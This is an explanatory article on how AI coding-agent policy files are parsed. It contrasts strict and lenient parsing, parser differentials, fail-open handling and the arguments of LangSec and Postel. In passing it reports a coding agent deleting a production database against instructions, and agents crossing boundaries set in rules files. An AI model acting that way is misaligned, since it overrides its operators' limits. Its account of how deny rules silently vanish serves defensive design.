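# Strict versus Lenient Parsing of AI Agent Policy Files

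## Agent policy files and the software that reads them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files, running shell commands, fetching web pages or calling outside services, and ordinary software carries them out. The model can choose badly, either by mistake or because a page it fetched contained planted instructions. Many agent products therefore let the operator (the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent) write a policy file that states what the agent may do, may not do, or must ask about first. A policy engine reads the file and decides whether each requested action goes ahead.

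Operators can make simple mistakes in a policy file, such as dropping a bracket, misspelling a field, or copying in a setting from a newer release than the one on the machine. The parser, the code that turns a file into a structure the program can use, then has to handle the mistake. Strict parsing rejects any input that does not match the specification exactly. Lenient parsing accepts irregular input by repairing it, guessing its meaning, or ignoring the irregular part. A bad guess in most configuration files causes a wrong colour or a lost preference, but in a policy file it can remove a restriction, and the agent may carry on with no sign that anything is missing.

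### What a policy file holds

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical case. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* includes a sample file, shortened here to one rule of each kind:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run lint)"],
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)"]
  }
}
```

The allow rule lets the agent run one shell command, a code style check, without asking. The deny rule stops it from reading `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. The policy file could also hold ask rules, which make the program stop and request confirmation, and sandbox limits, which the operating system enforces on shell commands and anything they launch. Plaskett (2026), in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, writes that OpenAI's Codex separates these two controls, with a sandbox mode that sets what the agent can technically do and an approval policy that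 sets when it must ask.

Organisations can lock settings for their developers. The sample file for administrators in Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* forbids two kinds of file read, disables the mode that skips permission prompts, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules in the developer's own files.

Many teams also restrain agents with plain English instructions, in files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` that go straight to the model. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. Text instructions influence what the model tries but don't change what the program permits. Plain English has no schema (a formal list of the fields a file may contain and the type of value each takes), so no parser can reject it as malformed.

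In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as they stood in April 2026, 14 of which let someone write a policy. They also classified 14 policy layers, a separate count because one product can have several. Claude Code alone contributes its instruction file, its blocklist and its hooks (scripts that run at set points in the agent's work). Five of the 14 layers rely on the model to obey text. Most of the others use a conventional rule engine, a hook or the operating system, and one uses a second model as judge. The most common written form is a configuration file with a fixed schema, such as the TOML files of Google's Gemini CLI. Eleven of the 14 layers are static, so their rules stay as they were before deployment while the agent's tools change.

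The five-in-14 figure is rough and supports little more than "a sizeable minority." Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation, and one researcher classified most of the material, with spot checks by another. In the text, they count the planning instructions of Devin, another coding agent, among the five, but their table of 14 production layers has no row for Devin and only two rows in natural language.

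Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this arrangement "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing. Direct measurements are scarce. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file, with permission prompts off, and found that they rarely tried to cross the boundaries. It could not show whether text alone holds a boundary. Because of a scripting error, only runs with a neutral file went without an enforcing gate at three of the boundaries. Across the ungated tests, 4 of 60 neutral-file runs crossed a boundary.

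*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), which collects 18,167 configuration files, cites an earlier study by the same team in which most repositories used only plain-text context files. In *Scanning the Harness* (2026), Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues scanned 2,660 agent setups on GitHub and found at least one of six kinds of exposure or conformance problem in 15.4% of them. Counting missing required fields and badly formatted skills (packaged instructions that an agent can load) as well raised the share to 17.9%. So much of what they found was risky content in files that a program could read without trouble. They did not measure the effects of these problems when an agent ran.

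### From bytes to a decision

A rule passes through six stages before it stops anything, and it can get lost at each.

The program first locates the file and reads its bytes as text. Anthropic warns that Claude Code on Windows no longer reads administrator settings from one older folder, so even a valid policy left there has no effect. According to Plaskett, Cursor, another coding tool, has a graphical editor and a command-line agent that take their permissions from different files, so locking down one does not lock down the other. A full disk can also cut a file short, or an editor can save it in an encoding the program does not expect.

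The parser then builds a syntax tree, a nested structure of keys, lists and values, according to the grammar of a format such as JSON, YAML or TOML. Claude Code's settings files are strict JSON, in which a comment or a comma after the last item is an error. Many other tools accept both in `.json` files, so someone used to one program can write a file that another rejects. A syntax error usually prevents the whole policy from being enforced, because the program has no tree to read the rules from. In YAML, indentation determines structure, so leaving out two spaces can put a deny list under the wrong key without causing a syntax error.

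The schema check comes next and compares the tree with the fields and types that the program supports. Its main problem is version skew, where the file was written for a newer or older release than the program reading it. For example, Anthropic documents a setting that restricts an organisation's developers to approved extensions but works only from version 2.1.82 onwards. Earlier versions ignore the key and keep loading every extension. The published schema can also lag behind the newest release, so an editor may flag a valid setting as wrong. Empty lists cause problems too. For several of Claude Code's administrator allow lists, a missing list means no restriction and an empty list blocks everything, so a tool that removes empty fields before saving would lift the block entirely.

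Most products then merge several files. Claude Code ranks five sources, from the organisation's managed settings down to the user's personal file. If a setting takes a single value, the highest-ranked source that sets it applies, while lists are combined. Under Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, no level can override a deny rule from another, so a user's own deny rule blocks something that the project's file allows. According to Plaskett, Cursor's `permissions.json` instead overrides the settings made inside the application, so an operator who expects lists to combine would misjudge which rules remain.

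Merging can also remove a whole policy without any error. When an organisation delivers managed settings by more than one route, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy key and ignores nearly everything in the others without warning. One setting in a web console can therefore make Claude Code ignore a file of deny rules, unless the administrator has turned on merging. Claude Code can also apply only part of a file. It applies the deny and ask rules in a project's shared file at once, but holds back the allow rules until the developer marks the folder as trusted.

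The engine then matches the final set of rules against each action the agent attempts, and the result depends on small conventions. In Claude Code's sandbox settings, a path with one leading slash starts from the root of the disk, but in a rule about reading or editing files, it starts from the project folder. `/tmp/build` can therefore name two different directories within one file. The rule `Bash(ls *)` covers the directory-listing command `ls`, while `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, also covers an unrelated program called `lsof`. A rule that uses a tool's on-screen label, "Stop Task", instead of its internal name, `TaskStop`, matches nothing, though the program warns about this at startup for deny and ask rules. Specialists also make mistakes with these conventions. Kapner and colleagues found that their scanner and the mechanical audit meant to check it made the same error about a documented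 exception to a permission rule.

Last, the engine reaches a decision, which can be harder when several rules match. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, regardless of how specific each rule is. A broad ban on commands for Amazon's cloud service therefore blocks even a harmless listing command that an allow rule names. An engine that prefers the most specific rule would permit that command under the same two rules. Some engines skip a rule that fails during evaluation. If no rule matches, the program follows its default, which may be to refuse, ask or permit.

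### Ambiguities that parsers resolve differently

Some irregularities have no single correct reading, so two programs can accept the same file but interpret it differently. Security researchers call this a parser differential. Five sources of ambiguity are common.

Duplicate keys, as in `{"max_edits": 5, "max_edits": 50}`, are the simplest example of a policy file that can be read in more than one way. The JSON standard recommends unique keys but does not require them, so many parsers keep the last value, some keep the first, and some report an error. A reviewer may stop reading at the 5 while the program applies the 50.

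Unknown keys are fields that the schema does not list. If an operator types `"denied"` instead of `"deny"`, a program that ignores unknown fields loads the file without a deny list and reports no error. The program cannot distinguish a typo from a feature added in a later release by the key alone, which is a large part of why ignoring unknown fields is so common.

Letter case matters both in field names and in the things that rules refer to. Some JSON libraries, including Go's standard one, treat `Deny` and `deny` as the same field, while many others treat them as different fields. Windows and macOS normally treat `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` as one file, while Linux treats them as two. Case handling can vary even within one product. In Claude Code, for example, PowerShell rules match regardless of case.

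A field may hold a value of the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, a list or a true-or-false value. In Python and JavaScript, any non-empty text counts as true when a program tests it directly, so the quoted value in `"network": "false"` can switch the network on. Products sometimes accept two types on purpose. One of Claude Code's login settings takes either a single identifier or a list, and an operator who has used it may reasonably expect other fields to be as flexible.

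YAML 1.1 treats `yes`, `no`, `on` and `off` as true-or-false values. YAML 1.2 reserves only `true` and `false` for this, but widely used libraries still follow the older rule. In the best-known example, Norway's country code, `no`, becomes false in a list of countries. A policy line reading `network: off` becomes false under version 1.1 but the text "off" under version 1.2. If a program receives that text and treats any text as true, it will leave the network open, contrary to the operator's setting.

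### Accepting a file and handling an error

Strict and lenient describe what a parser accepts. How the program responds to an error is a separate choice. It fails closed if it refuses the action or applies the most restrictive setting, and fails open if it continues without the restriction it could not read or apply. People often confuse the two and assume that a strict program must be safe.

If a strict parser rejects a policy file over one stray comma and the program starts the agent anyway, the agent runs with none of the file's rules. With a lenient parser, the program would have ignored the comma and enforced every rule, so strict parsing leaves the operator worse off in this case. A program can also combine lenient parsing with strict enforcement by ignoring fields it does not recognise and still refusing any action that no rule allows.

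Claude Code's documentation shows how the choices separate in practice. The format is strict, but if a user's or project's file is broken, an interactive session offers to fix it, exit, or continue without the broken settings. A non-interactive run, the kind that scripts launch, shows no dialog. It skips the broken file, or just the broken values, and continues with the rest. (An administrator's file gets tougher treatment, with some unreadable keys falling back to a stricter value.)

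A program can also fail open when every policy file is valid. According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, if an operator enabled the sandbox on a machine that lacked the software to run it, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran commands outside any sandbox. The `failIfUnavailable` setting made it exit instead. Another setting, `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, prevented Claude Code from starting until it had fetched the organisation's current policy from the server, which it otherwise did not wait for. Both settings control only how the program handles failures, so a stricter parser could not replace them.

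### A deny list without its brackets

An honest mistake makes the difference concrete. Imagine a simple policy format, belonging to no real product, in which an operator lets an agent run tests and read any project file except `.env`:

```json
{
  "allow": ["run:tests", "read:*"],
  "deny": "read:.env"
}
```

The file is valid JSON and the allow list is correct. The deny entry should be a list in square brackets, but the operator typed a single string. This example assumes that the engine checks deny rules before allow rules and, by default, asks a person about any action that no rule covers. The table gives five possible responses.

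| What the program does | Agent tries to run the tests | Agent tries to read `.env` | Parsing, and behaviour on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Refuses to start | No agent is running | No agent is running | Strict, fails closed |
| (b) Discards the file and uses its defaults | Asks first | Asks first | Strict; closed or open depending on the defaults |
| (c) Drops only the deny list | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Lenient, fails open |
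| (d) Drops the deny list and suspends the allow list | Asks first | Asks first | Lenient, mostly fails closed |
| (e) Converts the string to a one-item list | Goes ahead | Refuses | Lenient; no error remains |

Dropping only the deny list is the worst of these. The agent can then read the passwords without a prompt, and the operator would have been safer with no policy file, because the defaults would have made the agent ask first. The tests still run as usual, so nothing looks wrong. The harm comes from the valid `read:*` permission, which was reasonable only because the deny list limited it.

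Discarding the file and suspending the allow list produce identical rows only because the example is so small. If the file also contained a network limit, only suspending the allow list would keep it. Discarding the file also leaves everything to the program's defaults, and if those defaults permit any action that no rule mentions, the agent can do anything.

Even suspension is looser than the original policy on one point. The operator banned reading `.env`, but the program prompts for approval instead, and a tired person may give it. In an unattended overnight run, nobody can answer the prompt, so a cautious program has to refuse. The job then stops much as it would if the program had declined to start, but later and with a less obvious cause. Refusing to start shows the operator the error immediately, but every task must then wait until someone edits the file, including tasks that would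 never have touched `.env`.

Converting the string to a list gives the policy the operator meant, but only because the guess happens to be right. If the operator had typed two file names in the string, separated by a comma, the same conversion would produce a single rule for a file that does not exist. The program would then report a valid deny list, and the agent could read both files without asking.

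## The case for strict parsing

A program has to guess when it converts the operator's string to a list, and a group of security researchers holds that programs shouldn't guess at the meaning of input. They call their approach language-theoretic security, or LangSec. Len Sassaman, a doctoral student at the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven, and Meredith Patterson, a software engineer who had designed a grammar-based defence for databases, began to formalise it in 2009. Sergey Bratus of Dartmouth College and the computer scientist Michael Locasto joined them as co-authors, and the others continued the work after Sassaman died in 2011.

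The papers cited here cover network messages, security certificates and document formats. None of them covers agent policy files, so the reasoning that extends the argument to those files doesn't come from the papers.

### Valid input as a language

In the theory of computing, a formal language is a set of strings. A grammar is a finite list of rules that generates exactly the strings in the set, even if the set is infinite. The valid files of a policy format form such a language. A recogniser is a program that decides whether any given string belongs to the language.

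In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues describe the parts of a program that handle input as together forming its recogniser. If the recogniser accepts more than the programmer expected, later code runs on data that nobody planned for, and an attacker who chooses that data can steer what the code does. According to the LangSec project's home page, *Language-theoretic Security*, software that takes untrusted input can be trustworthy only if its recogniser matches the input language.

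The practical rule is full recognition before processing. *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a design pattern in which one component checks the raw bytes against a grammar, then either hands over a complete, checked object or reports an error. The rest of the program never touches the raw bytes. The aim is predictability. In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus contrasts a bridge, which engineers design for a known wind speed, with a parser, which has to withstand any input.

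The opposite habit is shotgun parsing, where programmers scatter checks through the code that does the work and hope that one of them catches each bad case. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues) points out that a program built this way can't simply reject invalid input, because it has already acted on part of it by the time a check fails. Bratus and colleagues illustrate the danger with XML, which lets a document pull in outside files while the parser is still reading. They counted 850 published vulnerabilities related to XML, 216 of them from that feature, and 96 related to JSON, which has no such feature. They didn't adjust for how much software used each format, so the comparison is only suggestive.

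A policy engine is a shotgun parser if it activates each rule before reading the rest of the file. In the file with the missing brackets, it would grant `read:*` before it reached the faulty deny entry. Under full recognition, no rule takes effect until the whole file has parsed without errors.

Momot and colleagues also advise that a program should reject an invalid input entirely instead of discarding only the invalid part. Claude Code's non-interactive runs go against this advice because they can skip a broken value and continue with the rest. Bratus and colleagues explain more generally that validity is a property of the entire input, so removing the offending characters doesn't make the remainder safe. The `read:*` rule left behind in the missing-brackets example illustrates this.

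The most concrete evidence comes from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Momot and colleagues reviewed reports on 47 vulnerabilities from January 2015 to June 2016 and estimated that 35 would not have occurred if the library's design had avoided seven bad habits of input handling. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. These two groups, about half of the 47, bear most directly on strict parsing. However, the researchers compiled the list of habits themselves and relied on their own judgement about which flaws a better design would have prevented.

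Much of the LangSec argument is about deliberate attack. OpenSSL reads messages from strangers, some of them hostile, but an operator's policy file comes from someone who wants it to work. This part of the argument therefore applies only to policy files that other people can change, such as the shared settings in a repository that a developer has just downloaded. The part about programs interpreting the same input differently applies no matter who wrote the file.

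### Why two exact parsers agree

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) defines a parser as sound if it accepts only valid files, complete if it accepts every valid file, and terminating if it halts on any input. A parser with all three properties accepts every valid file and rejects everything else.

Accepting a file is only half of a parser's job, because it also has to build a syntax tree. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, start from a simple model of a parser differential:

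- Parsers *P*₁ and *P*₂ both accept the language *L*.
- For some valid input *w* in *L*, both accept *w* but build different trees.

Suppose the specification supplies one unambiguous grammar, so every valid file has exactly one tree. Suppose also that two parsers accept exactly *L*, the set of valid files, and build the correct tree for each. The parsers then never disagree, because both build the same tree for any file in *L* and reject any file outside it.

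The parsers must share the grammar as well as the set of valid strings. Two unambiguous grammars for subtraction could accept the same expressions, with one grouping from the left and the other from the right. A parser using the first would read 8 − 4 − 2 as 2 and a parser using the second would read it as 6, although neither accepts anything invalid.

When Ali and Smith examined real differentials, they found that their starting model was too narrow. Often the input was outside *L*, and both parsers accepted it when they should have rejected it. One case involves Apple's iOS, which stores app permissions in XML. Several of its parsers accepted a malformed comment that the XML standard forbids, but they disagreed about which of the surrounding text the comment hid. In other cases the programmers had, knowingly or not, written parsers for different languages.

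Leniency matters here because it can lead two parsers to disagree about the same file. Suppose a policy engine accepts all valid files, the set *L*, plus a set *E* of irregular files. A checker, such as a scanner that reviews policies before release, accepts *L* plus a set *C* of irregular files. If both read valid files correctly, they can disagree only on files in *E* ∪ *C*, the files outside the specification that at least one of them accepts. In the table, A and B are valid files and X and Y are irregular.

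| Engine accepts | Checker accepts | Where they can disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | Nowhere |
| A, B, X | A, B | X: the engine loads a file that the checker rejects |
| A, B, X | A, B, X | X: both load it, perhaps with different rules |
| A, B, X | A, B, X, Y | X, as above; Y: the checker approves a file that the engine rejects |

When either program starts to accept another irregular file, *E* ∪ *C* grows or stays the same size, but the number of actual disagreements can still fall. If the engine already accepts comments and the checker is changed to treat them the same way, the two now agree on files with comments. But that agreement depends on two programmers making the same choice with no document that defines it. If the specification adopts comments and defines them, the files move into *L* and the problem disappears. When a program has to support a faulty client, Momot and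 colleagues recommend formally amending the specification instead of making a quiet exception.

The mismatches in these rows also differ in how much harm they can do. When both programs load X but get different rules from it, nobody receives an error. When the checker approves Y and the engine rejects it, the result depends on how the engine handles errors. An engine that fails open runs the agent without the approved policy.

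An exact checker rejects every invalid file, so an operator who sends every policy file through one can tolerate a lenient engine, as long as the engine reads valid files correctly. This protection fails if a file reaches the engine by another route, such as a developer's own settings folder.

### Which formats allow a proof of agreement

Testing can't prove that two parsers always agree, because a format usually has infinitely many valid files. A proof would have to compare the grammars. Whether two grammars generate the same language is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always halts with the right answer, for some classes of grammar but not for others.

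| Class of language | What a recogniser needs | Example | Is equivalence decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount of memory | Messages made of fixed-length fields | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | A stack as well, and no guessing | Nested brackets, as in JSON | Yes |
| Other context-free | A stack and the ability to guess | Strings that read the same backwards | No |
| Context-sensitive and above | Memory that grows with the input, or has no limit | Many formats whose meaning depends on distant parts | No |

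*The Halting Problems*, by Sassaman and colleagues, argues that a format should need the weakest parser that will do the job, and that programs exchanging data securely need equivalent parsers. A general method for confirming that equivalence exists for regular and deterministic context-free languages, though Géraud Sénizergues proved the deterministic context-free case only in 1997. No general method exists beyond those two classes, so LangSec advises designing every input format to fall within them. *The Halting Problems* names JSON as arguably the closest existing format to what it recommends for nested data.

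Agent policy files do reasonably well on this test. Plain JSON files are in the second row. YAML's indentation makes it not context-free, because a parser has to confirm that any number of lines begin with the same number of spaces. Banning duplicate keys also makes a format not context-free if operators can invent key names, since the parser must remember every name it has seen. A schema with a fixed list of fields avoids this problem, because the parser only has to record whether each field has appeared. Hooks do worst, since no general method can predict what an arbitrary script will decide.

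Ali and Smith found that the textbook results concern weak equivalence, but the property that matters is strong equivalence. Two grammars are weakly equivalent if they accept the same strings, and strongly equivalent if they also produce matching trees. The subtraction grammars are weakly equivalent but still give different answers. Strong equivalence rules out such a differential, and it is decidable for all context-free grammars, including those in the third row. The method for deciding it puts a pair of brackets around the right-hand side of every rule, so that each string shows its own tree. The bracketed grammars are deterministic, and an algorithm can compare them.

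This weakens one reason for staying inside the deterministic class, at least where both programs have written grammars. But strong equivalence demands trees of the same shape, so two sensible grammars with different layouts fail the test even if their writers meant the same thing. Ali and Smith leave the application to real differentials for future work, and they note that parsers in ordinary software often have no clean tree to compare. One they examined used a text-search command to look for a keyword. Momot and colleagues concede that Sénizergues's method is hardly practical for software developers.

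### A patch for Postel's principle

The best-known advice on the other side is Jon Postel's robustness principle, which tells Internet programs to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, proposed three amendments:

- Be definite about what you accept.
- Treat valid input as a formal language, and generate the recogniser from its grammar.
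- Treat the computing power of input-handling code as a privilege, and reduce it where possible.

Some advocates of strict parsing present it as a stricter reading of Postel's principle. An early version of the principle asks programs to accept messages with technical errors "where the meaning is still clear", so they argue that it never covered ambiguous messages. Whether the meaning is clear depends on what else the sender might have meant, and judging that requires knowing all the messages the format allows. This is realistic only for a format that is easy to parse.

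The meaning of `"deny": "read:.env"` is clear to a person despite the missing brackets, but only because the format has no other use for a string in that position. If a later release let `deny` take the name of a shared rule set, the same line would have two possible meanings, and adding the brackets would be a guess.

Sassaman and colleagues do accept some tolerance in the patch. They cite a 1989 Internet standard under which a program must not break when it receives a fifth error code, even if the specification lists only four. They approve because the code has a fixed length and doesn't affect how the program reads the rest of the message.

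An unknown key in a JSON policy passes the same syntax test, because the parser can find where the key's value ends and parse everything after it as before. But the key can change what the other rules permit. If the parser ignores a misspelled `"denied"`, every other line keeps the same syntax tree, but the limit on `read:*` is gone. The theory behind the patch measures how hard a message is to parse, so it doesn't measure this loss. The case for rejecting unknown keys in policies therefore needs an argument about permissions as well as one about grammar.

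### How tolerated errors become permanent

Leniency also changes what people write over time. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), an Internet Architecture Board document published as RFC 9413, makes this argument. To keep working with each other, programs permit an error. Because the error causes no trouble, nobody fixes it, and later programs have to permit it too. Eventually the error becomes part of the format in practice, whatever the specification says. In one case from the document, some widely deployed servers dropped a connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty field, even though the standard allowed such messages. Client software then had to avoid sending them.

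They describe two stable states. If most programs enforce the specification, a new program with a fault fails at once and its developer fixes it. If most programs tolerate a fault, new programs have a strong reason to tolerate it too. They call deliberate strictness "virtuous intolerance" and say it works because fatal errors get attention, but only if enough programs are strict for developers to run into those errors early.

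Agent policy formats are new, and Thomson and Schinazi expect tolerance to do the most damage in early deployments. If one popular agent accepts trailing commas in its policy files, operators will leave them in, and scanners, editors and rival agents that read the same files will have to accept them too. Trailing commas are harmless, but tolerating a misspelled or misplaced deny list would be worse. The file would appear to restrict the agent even though the list had never been enforced, and a later release that read the list correctly would break agents that people relied on.

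The document limits its advice to cases where people can update the software, and it allows that flexibility may help when users, especially non-experts, write the input themselves. This exception may apply to policy files, which are largely written by hand. The Architecture Board's approval was broad but not unanimous, and people in the wider standards community doubted that the guidance fits every situation.

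One of its own examples shows strictness failing in practice. The standard for BGP, the system networks use to exchange routes, required a router to reset the whole connection when it received an invalid update. Many operators' routers didn't, and often treated the affected route as withdrawn instead. In 2015 the standard changed to match, with precise rules for each kind of error. This made behaviour consistent without requiring routers to reject everything. For a policy file, the nearest equivalent would be to withdraw the permissions that a faulty rule affects, provided that every program does it the same way.

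### Fail-safe defaults

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made an older argument, from access control, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They recommended fail-safe defaults, a principle they credited to E. Glaser in 1965, under which a system refuses access unless something explicitly grants it. They argued that a fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse a legitimate request, and someone soon complains, while a fault in a mechanism that excludes access tends to let a forbidden request through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

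Much the same is true of allow and deny rules. If a parser loses `run:tests` from an allow list, the agent stops and asks, and the operator looks for the cause. If it loses `read:.env` from a deny list, nothing looks wrong, as with the missing brackets. The same parsing error is more dangerous in a policy that permits broadly and lists exceptions than in one that names each permitted action.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle concerns access decisions and doesn't require a program to reject an irregular file. An engine could accept the file and fully satisfy the principle by treating every unreadable part as granting nothing, as long as it doesn't drop a prohibition while a broader permission stays in force. The principle is therefore a strong reason to fail closed but a weaker reason to parse strictly. It supports strict parsing mainly where a program can't tell whether the unreadable part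 was a permission or a prohibition.

### Where strict parsing does not help

Ali and Smith sorted 18 known differentials by cause. They chose the examples as illustrations, so we can't infer from their list how common each cause is. The table gives one of their cases for each cause. The policy counterparts and the last column extend their work.

| Cause | Example | Counterpart in a policy file | Does rejecting irregular input help? |
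|---|---|---|---|
| Programming bug | Android's package checker and its installer read one length field differently | One program misreads a large numeric limit | Only if the bug lets in invalid input |
| Unclear end of a field | Two parts of a browser stopped reading a web address at different points | A checker sees a shorter path than the engine | Yes, if the format bans the confusing character |
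| One format inside another | Zoom's server and client divided a chat message differently after a text-encoding error | An encoding error moves the end of a JSON string | Yes |
| Different standard forms | Two web servers in an F5 product simplified an address differently | One program tidies a path before matching it and another doesn't | No |
| Ignored meaning | GitLab's front server ignored a header that its back server obeyed | An old release loads a new field without enforcing it | Yes, if the old release rejects unknown fields |
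| Ambiguous meaning | JSON parsers keep different values for a duplicate key | Two limits appear under one name | Only if every parser rejects duplicates |
| Human reading | A PDF prompt displayed a misleading file name | A reviewer misses the second of two conflicting entries | Only for errors that a program can detect |
| Ambiguous specification | Email parsers disagree about underscores in host names | The documentation leaves the reach of a wildcard unclear | No |

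Duplicate keys are the most awkward case for the LangSec position, because its proponents praise JSON. The JSON standard makes unique keys optional and requires parsers to accept every text that fits the grammar. Strict parsing in the plain sense would therefore accept a file with duplicate keys, and different parsers could still interpret it differently.

Some vendors go further than the standard and reject duplicates. Ali and Smith warn that such extra rules can themselves create differentials unless every parser in the system applies the same ones. A strict checker that rejects duplicates and a strict engine that rejects only wrong types will give different results for some files, even though both definitions of validity are defensible.

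LangSec researchers reply that the ambiguous specification is the defect. "A complete specification leaves no bytes to chance," Momot and colleagues write, and they list incomplete specifications and differing interpretations among seven bad habits. That answers the objection for the format's designer but does little for an operator, who can't rewrite the vendor's documentation and whose own checker may have to guess at what the vendor left out.

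Bugs are harder to prevent with strict parsing. In the Android case, the checker treated a length as a number that could be negative and the installer didn't, so the checker verified different bytes from the ones the installer unpacked. This required no disagreement about the specification. The fix eventually included using the same parser for both jobs. A policy engine with a similar bug could reject every malformed file and still misread a valid one.

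Generating parsers from a grammar, as LangSec advises, should make such mistakes rarer, because fewer people write parsing code by hand. The remaining ones are hard to find. Bratus told Farrow in 2020 that researchers had no effective way to search for differentials with automated random testing. Ali and Smith credit grammar-based random testing with many discoveries, but add that it can't show that none are left. Such testing also tends to compare syntax trees, so it would miss the difference between two programs that build the same tree from a policy file but apply its rules differently.

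## The case for lenient parsing

Most arguments for lenient parsing start from the advice of Jon Postel, who wrote many of the early Internet standards and expected specifications to be incomplete. LangSec researchers, by contrast, ask for a complete specification and a parser that matches it exactly.

### What Postel's principle was for

Postel first wrote the principle down in August 1979, in the RFC Editor's *Internet Protocol Specification*. He explained that the document aimed to be explicit, but people might still interpret it differently, and every program would have to work with programs written by others. He concluded that a program should send only well-formed datagrams, the packets that carry Internet data, and accept any datagram it can interpret.

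Eric Allman, who developed the mail program Sendmail, writes in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011) that two programs have the best chance of understanding each other if the sender follows the most cautious reading of an unclear rule and the receiver allows the most generous one. Suppose the documentation of a policy format doesn't make clear whether a folder path needs a final slash. An editor that always writes the slash will work with an engine that accepts both forms, whichever answer the designers intended.

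People still disagree about how far Postel's advice went. In *The Postel Principle*, a mailing-list message, Levine (2019) took it to cover ambiguous specifications but not other people's bugs. On that reading, a parser would tolerate the final slash but not a misspelled `deny`. Levine added that mail servers tend to be very strict, because badly written spam software makes protocol errors that real mail software doesn't.

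Postel's 1979 document also specifies that when two fragments of a datagram overlap, the receiving procedure uses the copy that arrived more recently. A policy format could treat duplicate keys the same way by stating that the last value counts, so a lenient parser wouldn't have to guess.

Robert Braden added a warning about attackers when he edited *RFC1122* (1989), which set out the Internet Engineering Task Force's requirements for computers on the Internet. He told programmers to prepare for every conceivable error and to assume that the network is full of malevolent senders trying to do as much damage as possible, so being liberal didn't mean trusting the input. He also expected protocols to change, which is the reason for the rule about a fifth error code that Sassaman and colleagues accept. He wrote that programs should log strange input and that vendors should choose defaults that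 follow the official protocol, even where other settings would suit faulty software better.

A policy engine that followed this advice would keep running when it found an unknown key, record the key where the operator could see it, and never write an irregular file itself. But tolerance is riskier for policies than for packets. Braden describes an Internet layer that may deliver data damaged, twice or not at all, and that leaves reliable delivery to the layers above. A program can discard a bad packet because another layer can notice the loss and resend the data. If an engine discards a deny rule, nothing restores it, though a sandbox may limit what the agent can do.

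### Broken pages and web browsers

Browsers have tolerated faulty pages since the 1990s for a commercial reason. Hantke and Stock (2022) explain in *HTML Violations and Where to Find Them* that when a strict browser failed to display a faulty page, users blamed the browser and switched to another. Those users hadn't caused the error and couldn't fix it. A developer who downloads a shared repository is in a similar position if someone else left a stray comma in its policy file.

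The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, tried strict parsing with XHTML, a version of HTML rewritten in XML. An XML parser must stop normal processing at the first syntax error. This rule rarely took effect because most sites labelled their XHTML pages as ordinary HTML, so browsers read them with the lenient parser, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a Leanpub book on HTML parsing. As of October 2006, no major browser had implemented the next version, XHTML 2, according to a history published by O'Reilly.

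That month Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's founder, conceded that the attempt to move the web to XML had failed. *Reinventing HTML* quotes his explanation that the public that produced HTML had not moved, "largely because the browsers didn't complain." Advocates of strict parsing can cite the same sentence, since it attributes the persistence of errors to tolerance. It fits the two stable states that Thomson and Schinazi describe in RFC 9413. Once most browsers accepted broken pages, a single strict browser could only lose users.

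Tolerance still had a serious fault, because nobody had defined it. Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML standard, compared how four browsers handled a fragment in which emphasised text ended partway through a paragraph. Leanpub reprints the results:

- Internet Explorer built a structure in which one piece of text had two parents, which breaks the rule that a page forms a tree.
- Opera built a proper tree, but displayed part of the text without the emphasis that the tree called for.
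- Safari moved the paragraph to a new place in the tree while it was still reading the page.
- Mozilla's browser could build different trees from the same page, depending on where the network had split the data into packets.

Hickson wanted every browser to build the same tree from the same markup under all network conditions. Opera, Mozilla and Apple had founded the WHATWG working group in 2004 with defined error handling among its principles, and Hickson released the first draft of the parsing rules in February 2006. For misplaced tags he adopted Safari's method, which he considered the least bad of the four. The finished rules cover all documents, "whether they are syntactically correct or not" (W3C draft, 2010). A checker still reports the errors, while a browser repairs them as the rules prescribe. Firefox adopted a conforming parser in March 2011, Safari in July 2011, Opera in August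 2012 and Internet Explorer in September 2012.

HTML5 provides the best answer to the argument that leniency creates parser differentials. Two lenient parsers that follow the same specification can disagree only on files whose handling it leaves undefined, and HTML5 leaves practically none. The standard (WHATWG, 2024) does let a program reject a page by stopping at the first error it doesn't handle. A browser and a checker can therefore differ on whether to continue, but if both follow the rules and finish reading, they build the same tree.

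Hickson thought no browser would use the permission to stop on errors. In *several messages about XML syntax and HTML5*, from 2006, he explained that it existed for checkers and data-mining tools, and in a later message he gave the example of a publishing system that assumes its input is valid. Gregor, another participant in the standards discussions, thought stopping was fine where someone could catch the errors before publication, but noted that people don't write many web pages by hand. Policy files are mostly handwritten, and an operator can test one before using it, so Gregor's distinction puts them closer to the strict case, except when a file arrives with someone else's repository.

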